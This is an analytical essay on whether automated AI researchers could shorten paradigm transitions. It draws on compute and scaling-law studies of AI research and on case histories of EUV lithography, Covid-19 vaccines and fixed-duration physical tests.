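Automated researchers run on the same kind of chips as the experiments that test their ideas, so a laboratory that adds researchers without adding chips has less compute left for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

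### From small runs to the frontier

A laboratory doesn't have enough compute to train every candidate model at full size. In 2024, OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development compute on final training runs and 90% on experiments, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If the 10% went to a single run, the other 90% was enough for nine more runs of that size, 90 at a tenth of the size, or 900 at a hundredth. Laboratories therefore test candidates at small scale first and drop most of them before the full-size runs.

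The smallest models have a few million parameters and can train on one chip. A new method fails at this size if it learns nothing or learns far more slowly than the current one. Sometimes a sound method fails because of its settings. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues report that they found it nearly impossible to scale up transformers trained with stochastic gradient descent, an older procedure, when each training step used more than 128 examples. Researchers long thought this procedure was inherently worse for transformers than the usual one, until others found settings that almost closed the gap.

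The laboratory then trains the candidate at several sizes and plots its error against the compute used. For language models the points tend to fall on a smooth curve, called a scaling law, which the laboratory can extend to sizes it has not tried. A candidate fails here if its error starts no lower than the incumbent's and falls no faster. It can also fail by chance, since a few noisy runs may give the wrong slope.

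Medium-sized runs test the candidate method together with the rest of the laboratory's recipe. Improvements often overlap, so a method that looked valuable alone may add little. Gundlach and colleagues measured a set of improvements one at a time and found that their savings, multiplied together, would have cut compute 21.7-fold, but using them all at once cut it 7.9-fold.

The last step is a training run at the frontier, which can take three months or more. A candidate that passed every smaller test can still fail if its performance falls below the earlier trend at a size nobody had tested. ASI-Arch tested its designs in stages but stopped at 1.3 billion parameters, far below frontier scale.

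### Methods that gain with scale

Small tests are a poor guide when a method's advantage grows with size. Gundlach and colleagues ran into this problem while trying to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed or replaced the components of a small transformer one at a time. Most of the changes researchers had made since 2017 each saved less than half the compute, and together they saved less than 90%. The savings were about the same at every size.

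They then compared the transformer with the network it had replaced, a recurrent network called an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. They trained both at a range of sizes and worked out how much more compute the LSTM needed to reach the same error.

| Where the two are compared | Compute the LSTM needs, relative to the transformer |
|---|---|
| High error, which a transformer reaches with about 10^15 operations | 7.9 times |
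| Lower error | 29 times |
| Compute levels typical of 2017 | about 77 times |
| Compute levels typical of 2023 (about 10^22 operations), extrapolated | 352 times |

The other changes brought the total to 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 72% of that came from the move to transformers and another 16% from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. For the smallest models, progress over the same decade was perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would have given.

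The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figure for 2023 rests on a long extrapolation. It's sensitive to the LSTM's slope, which Gundlach and colleagues may have estimated as too shallow, since few researchers have worked out how to scale LSTMs well. When they made the gap between the slopes a quarter larger or smaller, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gains. They also left out advances since 2023, including training models to reason.

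The transformer was ahead even in the smallest comparison, so a laboratory that ran only small tests would have noticed it but underrated it. However, part of that eightfold lead came from refinements made after 2017, and the original version would have looked less impressive. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of methods that do worse than the current one at small sizes and better at large ones, but they have no example of one.

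An invented case shows what a laboratory would see. Suppose a successor needs four times as much compute as the incumbent in the smallest test, and its relative efficiency grows with the fourth root of compute:

relative efficiency = 0.25 × (compute)^0.25

| Compute, as a multiple of the smallest test | Efficiency relative to the incumbent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 |
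| 10,000 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.9 |

The successor performs worse than the incumbent in every test up to 100 times the smallest size, matches it at 256 times, and needs only an eighth as much compute at a million times. A laboratory that drops any approach that loses its first test would never discover this advantage, however many researchers it had.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favored large runs, but suggest that people's choices may explain this. Laboratories were buying more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that used them well. If the supply of chips stopped growing, or an AI system had to improve itself on fixed compute, research might turn to methods that make small runs go further, as it already does to some extent in universities. Looking for successor paradigms that work in small runs would suit a laboratory with many researchers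 and few chips, though nobody knows how many such paradigms exist.

### Whether labor can replace experimental compute

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Here the inputs are labor and compute, whereas Tadepalli used σ for substitution between research tasks. At σ = 0 the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and trucks. Below 1 they are complements, and the scarcer one eventually caps output. Above 1 they are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. The table shows how much research output rises if a laboratory multiplies its labor and keeps its compute fixed, using the standard formula with labor and compute starting out equally important.

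| σ | 100 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | no gain |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2.00 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 266 times |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ for AI research using two models. In the baseline model, labor and compute are strong substitutes, but in the alternative they are strong complements, with σ close to 0.

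The baseline model counts the computing power available for research, while the alternative adjusts it for the growing size of frontier experiments. If a laboratory gets ten times as many chips while the largest training runs also grow tenfold, it can run only as many frontier-size experiments as before. Its compute has grown tenfold in the baseline model but not at all in the alternative. Whitfill and Wu conclude that AI research could speed itself up on fixed hardware under the baseline, but might not if progress depends on frontier experiments. They had little data, particularly on research compute and wages.

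Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, call the evidence mixed. They read the available data as ruling out a software-driven explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, but they don't know whether experiments do. They add that more efficient algorithms would not remove the limit by themselves. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for training reduces the compute each experiment needs, but it also lets the laboratory train a better model on the same chips, so the gap between experiments and frontier models does not close.

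The findings on scale suggest that each model could be right about a different kind of research. Most refinements to the transformer helped equally at every size, so researchers can test them on small models, and more labor should produce more of them. A successor whose advantage appears only at scale needs large tests, and extra labor can't replace the compute they require. If so, automated researchers would speed up work within the paradigm more than the transition to the next one.

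Cunningham and colleagues consider it unresolved how well labor can substitute for compute in AI research, and they suggest ways to find out. The best would be for companies to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and compare their progress. A company could save money by using AI labor for the experiment, or it could ask its managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

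Tadepalli's forecasting model leaves out training and experimental compute as possible bottlenecks. Progress kept accelerating in about half of its simulations, but that result assumes that neither one slows research.

### The strength of the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues calculated whether AI progress already speeds up AI research enough to sustain itself. By their estimate, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to an index of AI capability. They put the returns to research effort (r) at about 1, since efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The loop therefore sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research productivity, which takes a gain of 15% per point. They estimate the current gain at about 9% per point.

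Cunningham and colleagues estimated the current productivity gain per point by comparing two Claude models released more than a year apart, with a gap of 16 points between them. Engineers at Anthropic said that the company's Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, which works out to 9% a point. At that rate, 4.5 points raise productivity by a little under 50%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain. They also point out that faster engineers do not speed up research in proportion, because labor is only one of its inputs. If labor grew much faster than experimental compute and the two were complements, each further point would add less.

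Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which METR gave agents increasing sums to spend on making NanoGPT train faster. The agents found cheap improvements, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of speed. This suggests that current agents quickly run out of easy refinements, even on a small model where experiments cost little. Cunningham and colleagues still do not rule out that the loop of AI speeding up AI research will soon sustain itself, because they think the gain per point is growing.

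### Three months for a training run

Compute limits how many candidates a laboratory can test, and the length of a training run limits how soon it gets results. Chan and colleagues call training runs the most significant time-intensive process in AI research, but say there is no direct evidence on how much they would slow progress. Their three-month figure comes from a 2025 analysis that expected frontier runs to stop getting longer by around 2027.

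Suppose a laboratory's chips can train one frontier model in three months, and exactly one of four candidates will work at full size, but nobody knows which. The laboratory can test them in several ways.

| Plan | Time until the successor is trained |
|---|---|
| All four at once, each on a quarter of the chips | 12 months |
| One after another, stopping at the first success | 3 to 12 months, 7.5 on average |
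| All four at a quarter of full size, then the best at full size | 6 months, if the small tests rank them correctly |
| All four at a hundredth of full size, then the best at full size | 3.1 months, if the small tests rank them correctly |

Testing everything in parallel is the slowest plan because the candidates share one set of chips. The opposite happened with the Air Force's prototypes because the Air Force could pay for extra ones. A laboratory with enough chips for four frontier runs would finish in three months, but automated researchers don't supply the chips. Reliable small tests save the most time. No plan takes less than the three months needed for the serial step.

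Repeatedly improving an existing model does little to get around this floor on training time in a change of paradigm, because a new architecture has to be trained from scratch. Chan and colleagues also suggest making training more efficient, so that a model needs less of it to reach a given level of capability. That helps if the laboratory is willing to stop at the incumbent's level. A successor that needed an eighth of the compute would match the incumbent in about 11 days on the same chips. But a company facing competition would probably use the saving to train a stronger model for the full three months.

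### Predicting large runs from small ones

Most of these difficulties would go away if small runs reliably predicted the results of large ones. Chan and colleagues say that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales, and that more research could plausibly improve their methods. They also suggest that laboratories could shift toward approaches that need less compute, or make some algorithmic progress without experiments.

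The two works cited in support of extrapolation give reason for caution as well as encouragement. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws for language models and a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the rule gave too little to data. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the original runs. Within the range that Kaplan and colleagues had tested, their rule did about as well as the corrected one, and it fell clearly behind only at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that it wasted almost three quarters of the compute at 2023 levels. This error occurred with the incumbent architecture, the best-studied in the field, and a new paradigm would start with much less evidence behind its scaling law.

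Measurement error makes the problem worse. In the invented example, the successor is 7.9 times as efficient as the incumbent at a million times the smallest size. Suppose the laboratory measures efficiency only at sizes 1 and 10, and each measurement could be 20% too high or too low. A line through the two points could then predict a ratio anywhere from 0.8 to 72. Testing at 1 and 100 narrows the range to between 2.8 and 21. This takes about nine times as much computing power in total, and it would be enough to keep the successor under consideration even though it lost both rounds.

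Extra researchers could help without more chips by repeating small runs, tuning each candidate's settings, and studying why error falls at the rate it does. Small runs need little compute, so even a laboratory short of it can do many of them. Their value depends on the error curve staying smooth at sizes nobody has tried.

### Choosing better experiments

A laboratory that chooses its experiments well needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models choose experiments, using eight research problems with no published solutions in areas such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same for every participant, writes the code and runs the experiments. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, and runs one experiment at a time.

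For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same conditions but without AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt. They scored models by compute efficiency, so a model that reaches the expert's result in 20 hours when the expert took 40 has a multiplier of 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier for leading models, which reflects how fast they reach a given answer, has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it doubled every 14 months. The quality of the final result, regardless of the compute used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

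Jaffe and Sherburn also tried to improve the judgment of an older model, Opus 5.0, by making it keep reasoning while its experiments ran. It used compute about 1.4 times as efficiently, at 53% greater cost. This is close to a direct test of whether labor can replace experimental compute. The result is only weak evidence that it can, because the interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, which includes no gain.

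Several features limit what the benchmark can say about a new paradigm:

- Forty hours on one H100 supply at most about 1.4 × 10^20 operations, roughly a hundredth of the compute typical of a notable model in 2023. Nothing in the test depends on judging what will work at the frontier.
- Every problem comes with a quick, clean score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of two models fell by half or more, though four problems are too few to be sure of the drop.
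- None of the 540 official submissions they classified had a component missing from the published literature. Neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts. The human submissions contained no inventions either, so the problems may simply not have called for any.
- The best human participants measured how much results varied from run to run and ignored smaller improvements. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the leading models, rarely repeated an experiment. A habit like that would be costly for a laboratory trying to estimate a slope from a few small runs.

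Choosing well is also different from predicting the outcome. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the benchmark. The best have closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the lowest error that chance variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of it by late 2030. A model that could predict full-scale results this well would save its laboratory months, but these models were given earlier results and predicted further experiments of the same small size.

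Better judgment strengthens the feedback loop by making each unit of experimental compute more productive, an effect that Cunningham and colleagues left out. Jaffe and Sherburn include it and find that the loop could sustain itself over most of the plausible range if AI systems directed all experiments and no research money went to people. If a third of the spending still went to people, the loop would not sustain itself once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. Both results assume that judgment at the frontier improves as fast as it does on a single chip.

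With perfect judgment, the laboratory with four candidates would test the right one first and save 4.5 months on average. The run would still take three months.

### What AI researchers expect

In 2024 Leibowich and colleagues asked five AI researchers to imagine a laboratory with 30 copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast, and to say where progress would speed up and what would hold it back. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025.

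Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 of the interviews, and data in five. Some researchers regarded compute as an engineering problem that building more would solve, and others as a physical barrier to explosive growth. Ten interviews touched on a company's choice between using its chips for research and selling access to its models. One former employee of a leading company guessed that $100,000 of compute might do as much research as $1 million in salaries.

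People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong, and skeptics answered that companies have reason to exaggerate to please investors.

Fifteen of the 25 distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and many expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, not producing them. A doctoral student said it was impossible to predict which ideas would shift a paradigm.

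The sample was not random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. The interviews took place a few months before models' scores on TasteVal rose sharply, so some of these researchers may since have changed their minds about how well AI systems can choose experiments. That rise is not directly relevant to the compute limit that 11 of them mentioned.

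## Tooling, capital and physical testing

A firm with a new way of making chips, unlike an AI laboratory with a new training method, first needs suitable machines, materials and a factory, and some of these may not exist yet. The main argument against a large speed-up in physical technology is that most of a transition is spent waiting for equipment, money and test results, and little of it waiting for ideas. If so, the later stages would still take a long time however quickly researchers finished the search.

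### Complements and the incumbent's room to improve

Some new technologies displace old ones within two or three years, while others take decades or never succeed. Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, look for the reason in complements, the other things users must combine with a product to get its benefit. An electric car's usefulness, for example, depends not only on its battery and design but also on charging stations, which the carmaker may not control. A new technology can be better than the old one as a product and still lose to it for years because one complement is missing.

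The incumbent can also keep improving after the successor appears. The pace of a transition therefore depends on how much work the successor's complements still need and on how much better the incumbent can get.

Adner and Kapoor tested this on lithography, the step in chipmaking that prints the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. A lithography machine uses light or another beam to transfer the pattern from a mask to a wafer coated with a resist, a chemical that reacts to the beam. The machine needs both the mask and the resist, which are its complements. Ten new generations of machine went on sale between 1972 and 2009. Each could print finer detail than the dominant machine of its day, and customers knew about it and wanted finer detail, so under the usual S-curve model, all ten should have become dominant quickly.

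The table gives the time from a generation's first sale to the year its market share passed the incumbent's. G-line and I-line machines are named after the light of mercury lamps, and the numbers are wavelengths in nanometers.

| Successor's complements | Incumbent's room to improve | Regime | New generations | Time to dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly ready | Small | Creative destruction | Proximity, projection, G-line, 193 immersion | 3 years on average |
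| Nearly ready | Large | Robust coexistence | I-line | 7 years |
| Far from ready | Small | Illusion of resilience | Electron-beam, X-ray | Never |
| Far from ready | Large | Robust resilience | 248, 193, 157 | More than 11 years on average; 157 never |

Both forces affected the change from I-line to 248-nanometer machines, which first went on sale in 1988. The shorter wavelength needed a new kind of resist, and the number of conference papers on the problem peaked only in 1994. Sales took off as that number fell. Meanwhile, mask makers found a way to print 350-nanometer features with I-line light, whose limit had been 500 nanometers, so the new machines had to perform better to replace it. They took 11 years to become dominant.

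Electron-beam and X-ray machines faced an incumbent with little room to improve, and Adner and Kapoor expected a long wait followed by a quick takeover. It was G-line machines, which could use existing masks and resists, that quickly displaced the old projection machines, before anyone had solved the problems with electron-beam and X-ray machines.

The framework fits the ten cases partly because of how Adner and Kapoor measured its two factors. They judged how ready the complements were by counting trade-journal articles about mask and resist problems, including articles from the five years after launch, and a stalled generation would attract more such articles. They measured the incumbent's room to improve by how much it actually improved after the successor appeared, so a successor that was slow for any reason gave the incumbent longer to improve. The ratings were consistent with interviews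 with 32 industry experts, but those experts already knew how each contest had ended.

Eight of the ten generations were also versions of optical lithography. The other two, electron-beam and X-ray machines, did not replace it, so the sample contains no completed paradigm transition in the strict sense.

Adner and Kapoor's most useful point for assessing automated researchers is that a new technology cannot be widely adopted until its slowest complement is ready. Their example is the hydrogen fuel cell for cars. Whether engineers need four years or eight to perfect the cell hardly matters if the network of hydrogen stations will take decades. Extra researchers would shorten such a transition only if they worked on the slowest part and that part lacked research. Adner and Kapoor think that how quickly an industry overcomes these problems depends heavily on effort, investment and urgency, so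 more labor could help somewhat.

### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

The finest detail that a lithography machine can print depends on three things:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can use, and k1 sums up the quality of the mask, the resist and the process. The best 193-nanometer machines fill the gap between lens and wafer with water to reach an NA of 1.35. At a k1 of 0.3, they print features of about 43 nanometers. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, and at the same k1 it prints features of about 12 nanometers, even with an NA of only 0.33.

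Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s. His audience was highly skeptical when he presented them in 1986, according to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history published by ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines. Americans independently proposed the technique in the same years (Kinoshita, 2005), and Andrew Hawryluk of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory met an equally hostile audience. EUV already had inventors on two continents but lacked people willing to back it, so a larger search would have found nothing that the industry needed more.

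In the 1990s the industry pursued several candidates at once. From 1991 the US defense research agency DARPA paid for a range of lithography options, according to *The Fab*, an unsigned online history. The candidates came to different ends:

- X-ray lithography never got the masks and resists it needed.
- Electron beams could draw extremely fine lines, but slowly. An industry analyst's account, Chip History Center's *Lithography tool and competitive transition history*, blames an early price of $2.3 million per machine, low throughput and low yield, all of which its supporters largely ignored.
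- Ion beams never reached the market. ASML had considered them, along with electron beams, and chose EUV because it seemed the most affordable way to keep shrinking chips in mass production.
- Light of 157 nanometers, the next step for conventional machines, ran into trouble with lens materials. Intel dropped it in May 2003, at a time when EUV seemed only a few development steps away, according to Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited*.

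By 2003, parallel search had largely settled which successor to back, but the first commercial products came in 2019 (VerWey, 2024, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*). In the late 1990s, the industry had expected EUV around 2005 or 2006 (Nanowerk, 2014). Jos Benschop, who started ASML's program in 1997, had forecast volume production in 2006 and later admitted he was 13 years off.

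Several different obstacles filled those years, and different things removed them.

Money and attention overcame the lack of backing. The US Department of Energy paid for early work at its laboratories, on the order of $30 million by the mid-1990s if *The Fab* is right. *Hiroo Kinoshita*, an article from the optics society SPIE, reports that Intel's research director then concluded that the company's only viable course was a billion-dollar bet on an industry-wide project. *Extreme Lithography* (Diefendorff, 2000) reports that Intel, AMD and Motorola set up a joint company in 1997, which signed a $250 million agreement with three national laboratories.

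**Mirrors.** Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors where older machines use lenses. Engineers expected the optics to be the biggest challenge, but the problem quickly dropped off ASML's list of critical issues once the German company Zeiss showed it could make the mirrors. Zeiss did this with skilled people and very precise measuring instruments, and more such researchers could plausibly have done it sooner.

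The light source for ASML's EUV machines took far longer to develop than the company had planned. It drops molten tin through a chamber and hits each droplet twice with a laser, at 50,000 droplets a second, turning the tin into a plasma 40 times as hot as the surface of the sun. A chip factory needs about 125 wafers an hour to make the machine profitable, which takes 250 watts of light. ASML missed its published targets for years, which angered its customers. An engineer explained in Semiconductor Engineering's *The Evolution Of EUV* that the source also had to run reliably without destroying the optics beside it.

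Engineers developed the EUV light source through repeated trials on full-scale equipment, which required continued funding. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC agreed to put €1.38 billion into ASML's research over five years. In 2013 ASML bought Cymer, the company developing the source. Some individual parts were developed quickly. *Next year there'll be smartphones with EUV chips*, published by the laser manufacturer TRUMPF, describes a module that went from prototype to industrial use in nine months. But the source's total power depended on many such parts working together. More researchers could have helped design the parts, but they would still have had to test them in combination.

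**Masks, resists and design software.** ASML shipped its first pre-production machine to Samsung in 2010, and chipmakers took another nine years to put products on sale. Benschop says that they had to adjust the mask, the resist and the chip-design software together, because data from each part of the process influenced the others. This took trial cycles, and there were few machines to run them on. EE Journal (January 2016) counted about 15 machines sold in five years. A chemist with a hundred promising resists would have had to wait for machine time to test them.

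In the build-up that began in 2018, chipmakers spent billions on factories and machines. Money mattered most at this stage, but it did not produce machines at once. In 2022 ASML wanted to raise its output from 40 machines a year to about 60, and the main difficulty was its suppliers' capacity.

Meanwhile, the existing lithography technology kept improving. Chipmakers learned to expose the same layer several times, and by 2010 they could print 22-nanometer features with 193-nanometer light, according to Works in Progress' *How ASML took over the world*. Because EUV also needed new masks and resists, it belongs in Adner and Kapoor's slowest regime.

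The first products came 33 years after Kinoshita's 1986 talk. If abundant researchers had removed the 11 years before the industry committed in 1997, the transition would have taken 22 years and gone 1.5 times as fast. Halving the 22 later years would have saved as much time. Researchers could have contributed to some of that saving, for example by designing better mirrors and modeling the plasma. Hofman's account comes from ASML and favors perseverance as an explanation, so it is a poor guide to how many of the delays were avoidable.

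China's attempt to build its own EUV machine may provide a better test of what people and money can do. The state-backed effort employs engineers with experience at ASML and has reached a partial working prototype, according to *China's Chips Manhattan Project And The Semiconductor Skills Race*, an article in the trade publication EMSNow. EMSNow takes the case as evidence that industrial skill builds up slowly. Unlike ASML, the Chinese engineers started out knowing which approach works. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, 13 years before the first products, so the next few years will show how much of that interval a latecomer with many people can skip.

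### The Covid-19 vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccines of 2020 went through the same stages in less than a year. The fastest vaccine before them, against mumps in the 1960s, took about four years. Moderna's timetable began on January 11, 2020, when scientists in China published the virus's genetic sequence.

| Step | Ended | Days | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | January 13 | 2 | 1% |
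| Making it and preparing the first trial | March 16 | 63 | 18% |
| Early trials | July 27 | 133 | 39% |
| Large trial and review by the regulator | December 18 | 144 | 42% |

A million automated researchers working on the design could have saved two days at most. The most important contribution came from earlier research, which the short design stage doesn't include. Scientists working on related coronaviruses had already found how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognize. Others had discovered in 2005 that a chemical change to messenger RNA, the molecule that carries the instructions for the protein, keeps the body from reacting too strongly to it. The German company CureVac left that change out, and its vaccine was about 48% effective in its main trial, compared with about 95% for the Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech vaccines. CureVac also used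 a lower dose and faced newer variants, so the missing change may not explain the whole difference.

The US government's Operation Warp Speed reduced the risk of picking the wrong vaccine by backing six, based on three technologies. Two, both using messenger RNA, were authorized by the end of December 2020. US authorization of Novavax's protein vaccine was delayed until July 2022, largely by manufacturing trouble, and another protein vaccine, from Sanofi and GSK, had to be reformulated after a weak result in older people. If the government had backed only Novavax, Americans would have waited about 19 months longer. Developers also overlapped stages that companies normally run in sequence, preparing the next trial before the last had finished.

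Public money allowed manufacturing to build up earlier. Companies rarely build factories for drugs that may fail, but the US government agreed to pay for production before the trial results were known. It promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses in July 2020, and it paid for both Moderna's development and its first doses. The money couldn't remove every shortage. Pfizer halved its 2020 production target from 100 million doses to 50 million, partly because it needed more time to secure raw materials.

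A vaccine company could prepare a plant early because it knew roughly how to make the product and was unsure only of its effect on people. Chipmakers could not have done the same for EUV, because until the light source worked, nobody knew how to build the machines that an EUV factory would need. Paying in advance saves much less time when the production method still has to be invented than when only the test result is uncertain.

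### Tests that take a fixed time

Physical tests often last as long as the process they observe. These are typical durations in the 2020s:

| Test | Duration | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Processing a wafer in an advanced chip factory | Three months or more | Over a thousand steps in sequence |
| Charging and discharging a battery 1,000 times, one hour each way | 83 days | How fast the battery can safely charge |
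| Checking that a battery lasts eight years in storage | About a year, if heated | The speed of slow chemical reactions |
| Final-stage trial of a new drug | One to four years | How long the illness and side effects take to appear |

If a new chip process needs ten three-month rounds on complete wafers, each depending on the results of the last, the rounds alone take two and a half years, however many researchers there are. Engineers shorten this work by running only a few steps at a time, which takes days, but problems that arise between distant steps appear only on complete wafers.

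Heating a battery speeds up its aging. By a common rule of thumb, chemical reactions double in speed for every 10 degrees Celsius, so one year of testing at 30 degrees above a battery's normal temperature simulates eight years of aging. Engineers trust this rule for chemistries they know, but in a new kind of battery, heat may set off reactions that would never happen in ordinary use, or the slow reaction that causes aging may respond to heat differently. Accelerated testing is therefore least reliable for a successor paradigm, where the time saved would be most valuable.

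A vaccine trial has one part that more resources can shorten and another that they can't. It ends when enough participants have fallen ill to compare the vaccine with a placebo:

months to enough cases = cases needed / (people on placebo × monthly infection rate)

Suppose the trial needs 170 cases, nearly all of them on placebo. If 20,000 people receive the placebo and 0.5% of them fall ill each month, the trial takes 1.7 months, and doubling the number of participants halves that time. But Pfizer's two doses were three weeks apart, and the US regulator wanted participants to have a median of two months of follow-up after the second dose. Those periods would have been the same with 400,000 participants as with 40,000. The developers were also lucky that the virus was spreading quickly, because at a tenth of the infection rate the same trial would have needed 17 months.

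Institutions also add delays. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) notes that the US regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. The regulator must give at least 15 days' notice of such a meeting. A government could change that rule without any research, but it could not shorten the two months in which side effects might appear.

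### Whether automated labor would shorten these stages too

MacAskill and Moorhouse, who expect AI to produce a century of technological progress within a decade, accept that experiments, serial trials and equipment would make progress slower than their simple model predicts. But they argue that AI systems could replace some experiments with simulation, design the rest far better, and attract money for more equipment and for robots.

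They reply first that even with no progress in medicine, enough progress in mathematics, computer science and similar fields could still add up to a century's worth. That may be true of technology as a whole, but a high average does not help a firm waiting for a successor paradigm in its own field, such as chips or batteries.

**Simulation.** MacAskill and Moorhouse's best example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Scientists have used it to predict more than 200 million structures, which would have taken an enormous amount of work to produce experimentally. AlphaFold mostly gives the final shape, though, and laboratory methods still give more detail on features that matter for drugs. Prediction has also shortened battery tests. In 2020 a group from Stanford, MIT and the Toyota Research Institute used the first part of each test to predict how long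 a battery would last, then used those predictions to choose what to test next. They searched 224 fast-charging methods in 16 days, while full tests of all of them would have taken more than 500 days.

This thirtyfold gain came within one paradigm, with a model trained on tests of the same kind of battery. Someone with a new chemistry would first have to run enough long tests to train the model to recognize which early signs matter. Simulation is therefore likely to speed up refinements to an incumbent more than the first tests of a successor.

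Rentosertib, the best-known drug that AI helped to design, shows how much work remains after a fast search. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule for the drug, which treats a disease that scars the lungs. The company says it went from target to candidate in about 18 months, and it had the candidate in early 2021. Results from a trial of 71 patients, each treated for 12 weeks, appeared in June 2025. The drug would still need a larger trial before doctors could use it widely.

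**Equipment design.** AI agents already propose hardware designs, such as Frostbite, though nobody has manufactured it. Better design could save time wherever engineers know what they want to build. In the EUV light source, however, engineers repeatedly found that a design did not behave as expected, and a thousand designs would have helped only if someone could tell the good ones from the bad without building them. If each part took nine weeks instead of the nine months the laser module took, a company that needed the parts one after another would save a great deal of time.

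**Robotic laboratories.** Robots can run experiments day and night. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected the model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells and cut the cost of production by 40%. People still prepared and loaded the chemicals. The reactions were small and quick, so the system could run thousands in each of its six rounds. It also worked on a single well-understood protein with a clear measure of success. The experiment is good evidence that AI and robots can run more tests in each round, and weaker evidence that they can reduce the number of rounds. It has little bearing on tests that need a factory or a patient.

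MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems to first direct people to run more experiments, with robots taking over later. They also think that if experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth spending millions of years' worth of research labor on planning them. That planning could reduce the number of rounds of experiments, but how far depends on how much scientists could work out in advance from what they already know. The EUV engineers had strong incentives to avoid failures, and their light source still surprised them for years.

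A footnote in their paper, which they credit to Trammell, shows what happens if serial experiments become the limit. In their main model, multiplying research effort multiplies the pace of progress. In the footnote's version each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the pace, about 1.7 times today's. Ten million times the effort is seven tenfold increases, which makes progress about 13 times as fast:

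1 + 7 × 1.7 ≈ 13

That still just exceeds the tenfold pace they need. But this version leaves out the tendency of ideas to get harder to find, and they concede that the case no longer seems clear once that is included.

If AI companies earn a lot of money, they can pay for tools and factories, and investors will lend more on the promise of a better technology. EUV gives some support for this, since its largest customers paid for research they needed. But they did so in 2012, two years after the first machine reached Samsung, and the billions for factories came after the light source had been shown to work. Private capital tends to follow test results, so it shortens the build-up of production more than the testing before it. Governments paid for the vaccines at an earlier stage, but that was in an emergency.

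### Feedback through chips

If automated researchers improve chips, the chips can run more automated researchers, and this feedback might overcome these delays. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough research note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes two such loops in addition to the software loop. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also build the factories and the chips.

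The estimate for chip technology starts from history. Each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has recently doubled chip performance about five times. Forethought then adjusts the figure:

1. Human thinking is perhaps 60% of the inputs, which lowers r from 5 to 3.
2. Better chips also train more capable models, which might raise it to 6.
3. Ideas get harder to find, which lowers it to about 4.

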